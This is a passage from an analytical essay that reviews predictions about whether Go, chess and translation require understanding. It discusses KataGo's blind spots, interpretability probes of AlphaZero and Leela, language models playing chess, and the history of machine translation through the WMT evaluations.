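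KataGo also lost a series to a human in July 2026, but that loss had little to do with rings. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won 2–1 with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours a game. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes him avoiding fights and protecting his lead in the deciding game. Given these advantages, the result reflects how much stronger KataGo is than the best human.

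### People have blind spots too

Strong human players sometimes blunder, and nobody can search a person for weaknesses the way Wang and colleagues searched KataGo. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* imagined querying a simulated Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, millions of times and training a program on the results. Someone who then beat Carlsen using what the program found could hardly claim to be the better player. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to call Pelrine better than KataGo at Go. In Scientific American, Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

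KataGo compares less well with people on understanding. Tseng and colleagues ask whether a program can be made to commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not, so blind spots that people share don't count against the program. KataGo fails by this standard. People can also be fooled, but they usually learn more from it. A novice who has had the ring explained once can defend against its various forms, while KataGo trained on a great many examples and still lost to new versions.

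Still, KataGo does more than look up stored positions. Almost every game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, and KataGo judges nearly all of these better than any person. Its network also predicts who will end up owning each point, so it gives more kinds of information about a position than Deep Blue did. KataGo fails badly on one family of new positions, but because it handles almost all the others, it is better described as having a partial understanding of Go than none.

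### The scores

| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997: a century or more until a computer beats humans | It took 19 years | Aged badly |
| Johnson, 1997: decent play requires subtle pattern recognition and intuitive knowledge | Random games were enough for strong amateur play; the program that beat Lee used learned pattern recognition | Aged well in part |
| Johnson, 1997: a victory will be a sign that AI is starting to match the real thing | AlphaGo could only play Go, but learned networks soon did much more | Aged well in part |
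| McCarthy, 1997: a program must divide the position into parts | Nobody programmed AlphaGo to do so, but its network may have learned to | Not checkable |
| Fotland, 2002: strong Go programs will teach us more about human-like thinking than chess programs | They recognise patterns, but misjudge rings that amateurs read correctly | Aged well in part |
| Hsu, 2007: a trillion positions a second will be enough | AlphaGo won by another method | Not checkable |
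| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2014: random games and a dash of knowledge will match the grandmasters | Tree search did, with a great deal of learned knowledge | Aged well in part |
| Calo, 2016: AlphaGo lacks human-level understanding | Stronger programs of the same type fail where amateurs don't | Aged well |
| Littman, 2016: a machine built for one well-defined task can win at Go | AlphaGo was such a machine | Aged well |
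| Mitchell, 2016: AlphaGo cannot generalise beyond Go | It played only Go | Aged well |

Programs solved Go without general intelligence, if solving it means winning matches against the best players. The programs that Tseng and colleagues tested had not solved it by the stricter standard of never making a losing blunder that an ordinary player would avoid. Even so, a correct way of counting liberties, without general intelligence, would have been enough to deal with the ring.

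Johnson's "sign" is the hardest claim to score because it can refer to the winning machine or to the field. It was wrong about the machine, and he was right to withdraw it. But his 1997 sentence said that AI would be "truly beginning" to catch up, and read as a claim about the field, it has proved more accurate than his retraction. AlphaGo showed that training could supply judgments nobody knew how to write down as rules. Within ten years, networks that also learned their judgments from examples were translating, holding conversations and solving research problems in mathematics.

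## Learned chess networks: what they represent and where they fail

Deep Blue showed that a machine can play championship chess without understanding it. Whether a chess program understands chess depends on the program, but many people concluded from Deep Blue that chess programs in general don't.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started from the rules and learned chess by self-play and tree search, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program of the same kind. Even Stockfish, which still searches with alpha-beta, now scores positions with a small neural network. Deep Blue's programmers could list the chess knowledge they had given it, but researchers have to look inside AlphaZero's network to find out what it learned.

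### Human concepts in AlphaZero

After each of its 20 layers, AlphaZero's network represents the position as 16,384 numbers. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to find out which human concepts those numbers contain. One such concept is mobility, a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. The researchers took 100,000 positions from human games, had a program calculate the mobility score of each, and fitted a weighted sum:

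predicted score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

The z's are the network's numbers for a position, and the weights w and the constant b are the same for all positions. The fitting procedure penalized large weights, which pushed most of them to zero, so the probe had to predict the concept from a small part of the layer. The researchers tested it on 30,000 new positions. A perfect probe has a score (r²) of 1, and one no better than always guessing the average has a score of 0. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board and on random targets.

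For many concepts, the probes did better on the network's later layers than on the raw board. From the tenth layer, they could predict the overall evaluation by Stockfish 8, an older version of that engine, with an r² above 0.75. This became possible only between steps 16,000 and 64,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero was trained without human games or Stockfish's formula. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network takes account of at least one future move before any tree search begins. Some concepts, mostly about pawns, were hard or impossible to predict.

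McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all twelve where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because the engine's search will find it, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to include it in the evaluation.

These results show that AlphaZero developed something like the pattern recognition that Hearst thought programs needed. But a probe alone can't show how much the network's play depends on that pattern recognition, and the network may represent something that usually occurs with a concept rather than the concept itself.

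Researchers have also looked for concepts that people lack. For *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that might correspond to concepts. They kept a candidate only if they could teach it to another AI agent and it captured something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with parts of AlphaZero's search, and became better at solving such positions. The sample was very small, and practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, it seems unlikely that grandmasters could learn from a network that held only memorized moves.

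### Looking ahead without a search

Leela normally combines a network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) switched the search off to test whether the network alone considers future moves. The network could instead have learned a huge number of rules of thumb about the current position, such as that it is usually good to attack two pieces at once with a knight.

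"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook's arrival on h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

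Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change the numbers for one square at a time. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the right move no longer worked, then copied a single square's numbers from the second run into the first. Doing this in a middle layer for the square where White's second move would land had, on average, an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The same change to the most influential ordinary square would have cut it only to about 37%. The network's choice therefore depends on information it stores at the destination of a future move.

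A second intervention traced where that information goes. Attention heads in a transformer carry information from one square to another. In one head, the researchers set to zero the number that controls how much information flows from the destination square of White's second move to that of the first. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, yet changing this one cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

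Neither result shows what the information is, so the researchers also trained a probe. It predicted the destination of White's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Together, the probe identifies the information and the interventions show that the network uses it.

Jenner and colleagues show look-ahead only for difficult puzzles that the network solves, and for one line of play at a time. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed longer lines and found traces of the seventh move ahead, counting both sides' moves, which is the player's own fourth. Probes could barely detect it, though they did better than on an untrained network. He also examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line. When he corrupted the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other,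 as it should if it represents both. But the attention head that had a large effect in Jenner and colleagues' experiments mattered mainly when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. In other kinds of position, no single head had much effect, so the network doesn't seem to run one general look-ahead procedure.

### When the network finds the move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer's top choice was the winning move but the finished network played something else. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The network would have continued correctly if someone had played the first move for it, so its mistake did not come from failing to find the later moves.

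The researchers got much the same results when they repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles, so look-ahead was still working. Most of the winning moves were part of a sacrifice, and the network usually played quiet moves instead. Its last layers gave more weight to concepts such as king safety and less to attack. When the researchers changed the network's activity to counter this weighting, it played the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

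This intervention is good evidence that a learned preference for safe play causes many of the errors. It also limits what we can infer about skill from the look-ahead experiments, since a network can compute a winning line and still lose the game. It is weaker evidence against understanding, because people also find sacrifices and then decide against them, although they rarely reject a mate in two that they have seen. The network that Sandmann and colleagues studied has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, this output disagreed with the one that chose the move, rating the position after the right move above the position after the move played.

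### Chess from a shuffled start

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess without search. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's judgments. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from ten million online games, which gave 15.3 billion examples. The network estimates the same chance for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. On the chess site Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs, perhaps because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes and don't resign lost games.

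The network can't have reached that level by memorizing positions, since nearly every game soon reaches a new one. It solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data. But in overwhelmingly won positions, it sometimes failed to finish the game because it rated many moves as equally good, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in these cases.

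Chess960, Bobby Fischer's version of chess with a shuffled back row, is a natural way to test how such a network handles changed inputs. Dennett had left open whether the change would hurt people's play or computers' play more.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained their own network of the same size, using a version of the same method, and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It also played on Lichess:

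| Game | Legal moves | Rating relative to the tournament average | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | +88 | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | −110 | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | −350 | 1178 |

Nothing forced the network to play legal moves, so it had learned the rules well enough to apply them to unfamiliar positions. Relative to Stockfish, it played much worse in Chess960 than in standard chess, but its strength relative to its Lichess opponents barely changed. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches in the same way wherever the pieces start, while people also rely on familiar patterns and openings. If so, shuffling the pieces hurt the network and its Lichess opponents about equally. The network is "far weaker" at Chess960 when judged against a searching engine, but a test of understanding should also measure how much worse people play.

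Horde is a harder change, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. The network came last in its tournament, but it won 76 of 250 games as Black, playing for a goal it had never trained on. This shows some transfer, though most human players on Lichess did better.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested concepts in the network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained. One probe recognized strong knight positions 83.6% of the time in standard chess but only 72.4% in Chess960. They conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. The drop doesn't establish that, because they had trained the probe on standard positions and the probe itself may have failed to transfer. Probes trained only on Chess960 did no better overall, but there were just 40 example positions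 for each concept.

They also found that human concepts become harder to read in the later layers, which they call "alien". McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar decline in AlphaZero and gave a less dramatic explanation, that the network may use a concept in an early layer and then discard it.

### A draw that looks hopeless

Some positions are easy for people and hard for engines. Penrose positions are named after the physicist Roger Penrose, who believes that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. In the best-known one, which the Penrose Institute published in 2017, White is to move. Letters name the columns from left to right, and numbers name the rows from White's side:

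| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King | e2 | a6 |
| Queen | none | a5 |
| Rooks | none | a4, b5 |
| Bishops | none | e5, f4, g3 |
| Pawns | a2, b3, c4, c6 | a3, a7, b4, b6, c5 |

By Shannon's values, Black has 33 points of material and White has 4. An evaluation function based on material will therefore call the position hopeless for White, but it is a draw:

1. Black's queen and rooks are walled in by pawns and by each other, and none of Black's pawns can advance.
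2. Black's king has one empty square beside it, b7, and White's pawn on c6 attacks that square.
3. Black can therefore move only the bishops. All three are on dark squares, and a bishop never leaves its colour.
4. White's king and pawns are all on light squares. If White moves only the king, and only diagonally, Black can never give check or capture anything.
5. After fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, White can claim a draw.

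White can lose only by trying for more than a draw, for example by capturing a rook, which lets the queen out. The key step is answering Davis's question of whether a bishop on a black square will ever be on a white one. People who can answer it don't need to search, whereas a program that relies on search would have to look a hundred half-moves ahead to reach the fifty-move rule. Three bishops on one colour can arise only when pawns promote to bishops, which almost never happens in real games, so experience from self-play is of little help, as with the rings in Go.

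In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues tried to reduce such blind spots by training a varied team of AlphaZero players. One network played for the whole team, and an extra input determined which member it played as. All but one of the members were rewarded both for winning and for putting their pieces on different squares from their most similar teammate. The second reward disappeared once the two were different enough, so that variety didn't weaken their play too much.

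The team solved more puzzles than ordinary AlphaZero on five difficult sets, and it also succeeded on Penrose positions. Part of the gain came from having more attempts, because one measure counted a puzzle as solved if any member found the answer. But a single member also beat ordinary AlphaZero on the puzzles. In full games, the best member was 30 rating points stronger than AlphaZero, and the team was 50 points stronger when it could choose a member to suit the opening.

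So at least some of AlphaZero's failures came from the particular games it learned from, and a similar program could avoid them. This is evidence that Penrose positions don't mark a permanent boundary between people and machines, but it doesn't show that any team member solved them by noticing that bishops stay on one colour.

### Language models at the board

A language model can at least try to answer Davis's questions, but for some time language models played much worse than chess programs. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 of them against an opponent that chose its moves at random. A model could request the board or a list of legal moves before moving. Models trained to reason at length before answering won 45% of their games on average, and the others won less than 1%. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at its medium setting. At its low setting,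 it earned a rating of 758 against a chess engine, slightly above the average player on chess.com.

Random play rarely produces a checkmate, and few of the models lost that way. Most of their losses came from invalid replies, so the results partly measure how well the models follow instructions. The format matters too. Ruoss and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older and generally weaker model, the full record of each game and measured a Lichess rating of 1755 against other programs. The two rating scales differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. All these results are for models released by 2025 and don't establish a limit for later ones.

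*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) systematically tests models on questions like Davis's. Its 3,500 items range from identifying which squares a piece controls to choosing the written comment that best explains a position. The models tested had weaknesses in all five categories, including the basic rules. Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play, these models could answer some questions, but they mostly played badly.

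Other researchers have trained language models specially for chess and taken high puzzle scores as evidence of understanding. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested this with a tiny network, KinGPT, which learned only from 13.4 million positions paired with their best moves. On checkmate puzzles, KinGPT found the right move in 84.6% of positions. ChessGPT, a model more than a hundred times larger that had also trained on writing about chess, scored 27.9%. A version of KinGPT trained on a much smaller set of positions from engine games scored 2.2%.

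Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores. The experiment shows that a network can solve these puzzles without being able to explain a move or play a good game, so a high score is weak evidence of either ability. But it doesn't show that KinGPT understands nothing about the puzzles, since the test positions were new to it. "Pattern-matching" describes a mechanism and calls for the same caution as "it only searches".

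### What the verdict on Deep Blue covers

Chess programs don't need general intelligence to play well. Deep Blue didn't have it, and neither do AlphaZero, Leela or the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, none of which can do anything outside the games they learned. Hofstadter's 1979 forecast is therefore wrong about every strong engine, however it works.

The claim that strong chess programs don't understand chess fits Deep Blue much better than the learned networks. By the tests of understanding used here, Leela's network partly understands chess. It represents threats and future moves, uses them to choose its move, and can handle positions it wasn't trained on. But in some positions its middle layers identify a checkmate and the network still chooses another move.

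Hearst's mistake about the need to perceive patterns also looks smaller now. The network without search evaluates each of about thirty moves once. To play at grandmaster level that way, it had to learn to judge directly much of what Deep Blue worked out by searching. A weaker version of Hearst's claim, that a player that can't search much needs to recognize what matters in a position, therefore remains plausible.

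## Translation: from word statistics to language models

Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, set off much of the early research on machine translation with *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), a memorandum he sent to some two hundred acquaintances. He warned them that his ideas were probably naive. He had heard a wartime story about a mathematician who deciphered a coded Turkish message without knowing Turkish, or even that the message was in Turkish, presumably by using statistics about letters. Weaver wondered whether a computer could treat a Russian article the same way, as English written in a strange code.

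Weaver also described how a machine might settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. Someone who sees only the word "fast" through a hole in a mask can't tell whether it means rapid or motionless. If the hole also shows enough words on either side, the meaning becomes clear. This comes close to a dispensability claim, because the method relies on neighbouring words and Weaver doesn't mention the machine knowing what the text is about. He thought "perfect" translation was almost surely unattainable but translation with a known percentage of errors was almost surely attainable, and he saw little prospect for literary translation.

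According to the historian Hutchins (1999), researchers soon recognised the argument from codes as a fallacy. A coded message has an original that the right key restores exactly, whereas a Russian article has no English original. (The analogy later proved useful in the other direction. Language Log's *Translation as cryptography as translation* describes how researchers decoded a 250-year-old secret message in 2011 with methods from statistical translation.)

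### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in 1952. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he tried to prove that the field's main goal was out of reach. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it. Every competent reader knows that this pen is a playpen. A translator into most languages has to know it too, because those languages have separate words for playpens and writing pens.

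His argument runs as follows:

1. To choose the right sense of "pen", the translator has to know the relative sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens.
2. No "existing or imaginable program" can give a computer such knowledge.
3. Sentences like this occur at least sometimes.
4. A machine therefore cannot match a qualified translator unless a person corrects its output.

*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which he attached this argument, calls the argument almost a full demonstration that the goal is unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". The standard was the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes.

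The first premise is too strong for the example. The story mentions a small boy and a toy box, and such words appear much more often near mentions of playpens than near mentions of ink. A program that counted neighbouring words could pick the right sense of "pen" without knowing any sizes. But Bar-Hillel also gave a better pair of sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". They contain the same words, so a program that ignores word order will give "pen" the same sense in both and get one wrong. This is a changed-input test, and knowledge of sizes is the obvious way to pass it.

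Bar-Hillel's second premise is false. When his colleagues asked why nobody could simply supply the machine with the knowledge, he called a machine with a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", since people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. But a program that stores the number eight and can compare numbers has all those facts too. The real difficulty was getting millions of ordinary facts into the machine, which language models do by training on text. *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (2020), by Xikun Zhang and colleagues, used probes to look for the sizes of objects in early language models and found a significant amount of this information, though too little for general common-sense reasoning.

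The third premise is safe to accept. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, but their frequency matters more than he allowed. If qualified translators also make mistakes, a machine could mistranslate an occasional "pen" and still match them on average by making fewer mistakes elsewhere. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true.

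Elsewhere in the survey he made a narrower claim, that machines unable to learn would never consistently produce high-quality translations. This claim is hard to reconcile with "altogether", and it has held up much better. But he did not build on it, and in Bar-Hillel (1962) he held that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified translators' work, even for scientific texts.

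Oettinger (1963), who worked on automatic translation at Harvard, broadly agreed with the critique. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, found no prospect of useful machine translation any time soon, and American funding for it mostly ended.

### Translation by probability

In 1988 researchers at IBM revived Weaver's statistical approach and submitted a paper on it to a conference. An anonymous reviewer wrote that everyone had recognised the approach as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". Peter Brown and colleagues published the method in 1990 and its mathematics in 1993.

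Given a French sentence f, their program looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability that somebody would write e in English, and P(f | e) is the probability that a translator given e would produce f. By Bayes' rule, the probability of e given f is the product of these two divided by P(f). P(f) is the same for every candidate e, so the program does not need to compute it.

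The program learned its translation probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in both languages. Nobody told it which word goes with which. Suppose its whole library consists of two translated pairs, "maison blanche" with "white house", and "maison" with "house". At first it gives every pairing of words an equal chance. In the second pair, "maison" can only come from "house". In the first pair, each French word is equally likely to come from either English word. The program adds up these fractional counts, turns them into new probabilities, and repeats:

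| Probability | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "maison", given "house" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| "blanche", given "white" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

As "house" increasingly accounts for "maison", "white" is left to account for "blanche". With more rounds, both probabilities approach 1.

To translate "maison blanche", the program then compares candidates. The figures here are invented, and assume that a larger library has given "maison" a probability of 0.8 from "house" and 0.3 from "home", and "blanche" a probability of 0.5 from "white":

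| Candidate e | P(e), per million | P(f given e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| white house | 20 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 8.00 |
| house white | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.04 |
| white home | 1 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.15 |

This simple version ignores word order, so it gives "white house" and "house white" the same translation probability. English speakers rarely write "house white", so P(e) is higher for "white house" and the system chooses it.

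In the 1990 test, the program translated 73 French sentences with a small vocabulary, and 48% of the results were acceptable. It estimated P(e) using only each word and the one before it. Weaver's window of context was therefore very small, and such a program could not distinguish a playpen from a writing pen if the deciding word were six words away.

The best-known slogan of the statistical school is Frederick Jelinek's. Jelinek, who led IBM's speech recognition group and co-wrote the 1990 paper, supposedly said, "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up." He later gave the wording as "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves" and dated it to a workshop in 1988. Others remember a milder version in which the linguist leaves rather than being fired. All the versions are about speech recognition, and they mean that a program can do without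 linguists' hand-written rules, which is a much weaker claim than that translation needs no understanding. Brown and colleagues did not claim even that much, and in 1993 they hoped to bring linguistics into "a secure probabilistic framework".

In 2009, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued more broadly that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. Translation was one of their main examples. Their emphasis on data has held up, but the systems that replaced statistical translation were far from simple.

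### Encoders, decoders and attention

Neural translation systems of the mid-2010s have two parts. The encoder turns each word of the source sentence into a list of numbers that also depends on the other words and their order. "Pen" can therefore get different lists in "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". The decoder writes the translation one word at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the source and the words it has written so far.

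Attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced in 2014, controls how much each source word contributes to the next step. The network computes a score s for each source word and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

It then multiplies each word's list of numbers by that word's weight and adds up the results. If the source is "and her car" and the scores are 0, 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the next word depends mostly on "her". Training adjusts the network to give higher probability to the words that human translators chose. Nobody programs in the size of a toy box, but a network that represents sizes could make fewer errors on sentences where size matters.

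Researchers needed a quick way to compare such systems, and for years they mostly used BLEU, which an IBM group introduced in 2002. As *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) explains, such metrics match the words of a translation against those of a human reference. BLEU counts the share of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and quadruples of words that also occur in the reference, and combines the four shares:

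BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it is less than 1. Suppose the reference is "the box was in the playpen", and a machine writes "the box was in the inkwell". Five of its six words match, as do four of its five pairs of consecutive words, three of its four triples and two of its three quadruples. The product of these fractions is 1/3, so BLEU is 0.76. Another machine writes "the playpen held the box", which is correct, but none of its triples match, so its score is 0. Researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where such extremes matter less, but it still rewards shared wording over shared meaning. Human judges are therefore needed to test a claim that a machine matches human translators.

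### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to the machine's translations and to human ones. Bilingual raters scored one sentence at a time.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk answered that August by showing the same translations to professional translators, who compared the human and machine versions in pairs. Some saw single sentences and others saw whole articles:

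| Question and material | Preferred human | Preferred machine | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 50% | 22% | 29% |

The machine translated at least as accurately as the human translators when raters judged one sentence at a time, as Microsoft had found. When raters read whole articles, they could see errors that single sentences hide, such as one name translated in several different ways. Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that the test was flawed because half of its "Chinese" text had originally been written in English, and translated text is easier for machines to translate back.

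So Microsoft had shown parity on a measure that left out part of a translator's job. But CUBBITT, a network built at Charles University in Prague that only translated between English and Czech, soon did well under stricter conditions. Martin Popel and colleagues reported in 2020 that judges who could see the surrounding text thought its translations of English news preserved meaning better than a professional agency's, though the judges found the agency's Czech more fluent.

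### His car and her car

Hofstadter, whose forecast about chess had failed in 1997, examined Google Translate in an essay for The Atlantic in January 2018. In one of his examples, a couple has two of everything: "There's his car and her car, his towels and her towels". In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not with the owner. "His car" and "her car" are both "sa voiture", so Google Translate produced "sa voiture et sa voiture". A person who understands that the point of the sentence is the contrast between the owners adds "à lui" and "à elle" (literally "to him" and "to her") to preserve it.

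The example shows, without any appeal to consciousness, that Google Translate had missed the point of this sentence. The sentence contained all the necessary information, so a lack of context can't explain the error. But the example has lost most of its value as a test for later systems. A programmer could write a rule for paired possessives, and Hofstadter's own French version has been online since 2018, so a language model could have learned it.

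He also thought machines would translate novels, poems and jokes superbly only when they were as full of ideas, emotions and experience as people are. He saw no reason in principle why this could not happen one day, but he believed it was still "extremely far away".

In a podcast interview in 2023, he said that his belief system was collapsing. He listed improvements in translation among the developments that had shaken it, along with chess, Go and programs that wrote poetry. He had expected computers to need hundreds of years to approach the human mind, and now thought they might overtake it in five years or twenty. He said of systems such as GPT-4 that it felt as if something was there that "merits the word 'I'".

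In 1996 Hofstadter decided that chess needed less thought than he had believed. In 2023 he instead credited language models with more of a mind than he had before. So he can't fairly be accused of the AI effect, but his feeling that the models have an "I" is no easier to check than Searle's conviction that they don't.

### Current quality

The most useful regular evidence comes from WMT, an annual conference whose organisers have many systems translate the same new texts and have people rate the results. In 2024, the human translations were in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. The title of Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, ends with the statement that machine translation "is not solved yet".

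The next year the organisers chose harder texts. In Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 pairs. The best system overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or beat the human translation in 10 of 16. These are some of the average ratings out of 100:

| Translation | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
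|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

Professional translators produced the human versions, but nobody checked them as carefully as a publisher or a court would. They are a fair test of Bar-Hillel's standard, which was only the quality of an average qualified translator, though a weak measure of the best human work. Machines have met his standard in several language pairs. When translating into Egyptian Arabic, they often wrote Standard Arabic instead of the dialect. The Maasai results are very weak evidence, since even the human translation scored below 10.

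The raters' speed affected what they found. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional linguists re-rate part of the 2024 English–Russian material. The original raters had spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage, while the linguists spent more than six minutes and marked seven times as many errors. In the linguists' overall scores, the human translation and the best system were practically tied, at 83.9 each. The researchers conclude that the best systems may have overtaken the human translator in accuracy but still trail in fluency, as CUBBITT did. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was among the eight rated but came only fifth in the overall scores.

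Those hidden errors bear out another of Bar-Hillel's warnings. He thought a smooth translation with occasional mistakes was dangerous because the reader would get few clues that anything was wrong. Automatic judges are fooled even more easily. For WMT's 2026 task, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, used such judges to pick the best of several machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. A language identifier flagged 154 of the winners as being in the wrong language, mostly good Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. (A few of the flags were false alarms.)

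Ten of the language pairs in the 2026 task had no human translation. For the others, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives an automatic judge's ranking. Machine translations that a person had corrected came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. An automatic judge may prefer polished text, so this is weak evidence about human translators. It does suggest that an editor can still improve on the machine's output, and Bar-Hillel recommended that kind of partnership in 1960. *REBEAL* (2026) compares human references with the systems in earlier WMT campaigns, and its subtitle begins "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation".

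### Literary translation

In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Bar-Hillel (1954) wrote that a good translator of novels needs, among other things, knowledge of the author's life and of the society in the book, imagination, and some creative ability. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up all hope of an acceptable machine translation of real literature.

Literary texts got the highest ratings of any kind of text at WMT in 2025. This is a weaker refutation than it seems, because the organisers had selected the news texts for difficulty but not the literary ones. The English literary text was two chapters of amateur fiction from a fan website. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that raters who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice.

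One of the 2025 analyses tried to correct for this by marking good passages as well as bad ones. A single researcher reread 40 documents in Serbian, only some of them literary, and looked for phrases that departed from the English wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Such phrases made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.6% in Gemini's. GemTrans, a middling system, had 5.7%, but it also made many grammatical mistakes. So machines can produce idiomatic phrasing, at least in small amounts.

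Human translators do better in studies that use published books as the standard. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger, 2025) compared published translations with the output of nine systems. When raters only had to pick the best and worst versions, they identified the human one 80 to 100% of the time. When students marked errors instead, they judged nearly 60% of the human translations to be no better than the machine's. The language models' versions were more literal and less varied. Newer models may well do better, but the rating method affected the results so much that there is reason to distrust any claim about literary translation based on counting errors.

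### Did the hard cases need broad knowledge?

CUBBITT is good evidence that news translation is not AI-complete, since it matched professional translators on accuracy and could do nothing but translate. It is less clear whether it understood the news, because it may have represented much of what a text said but could not answer questions about it.

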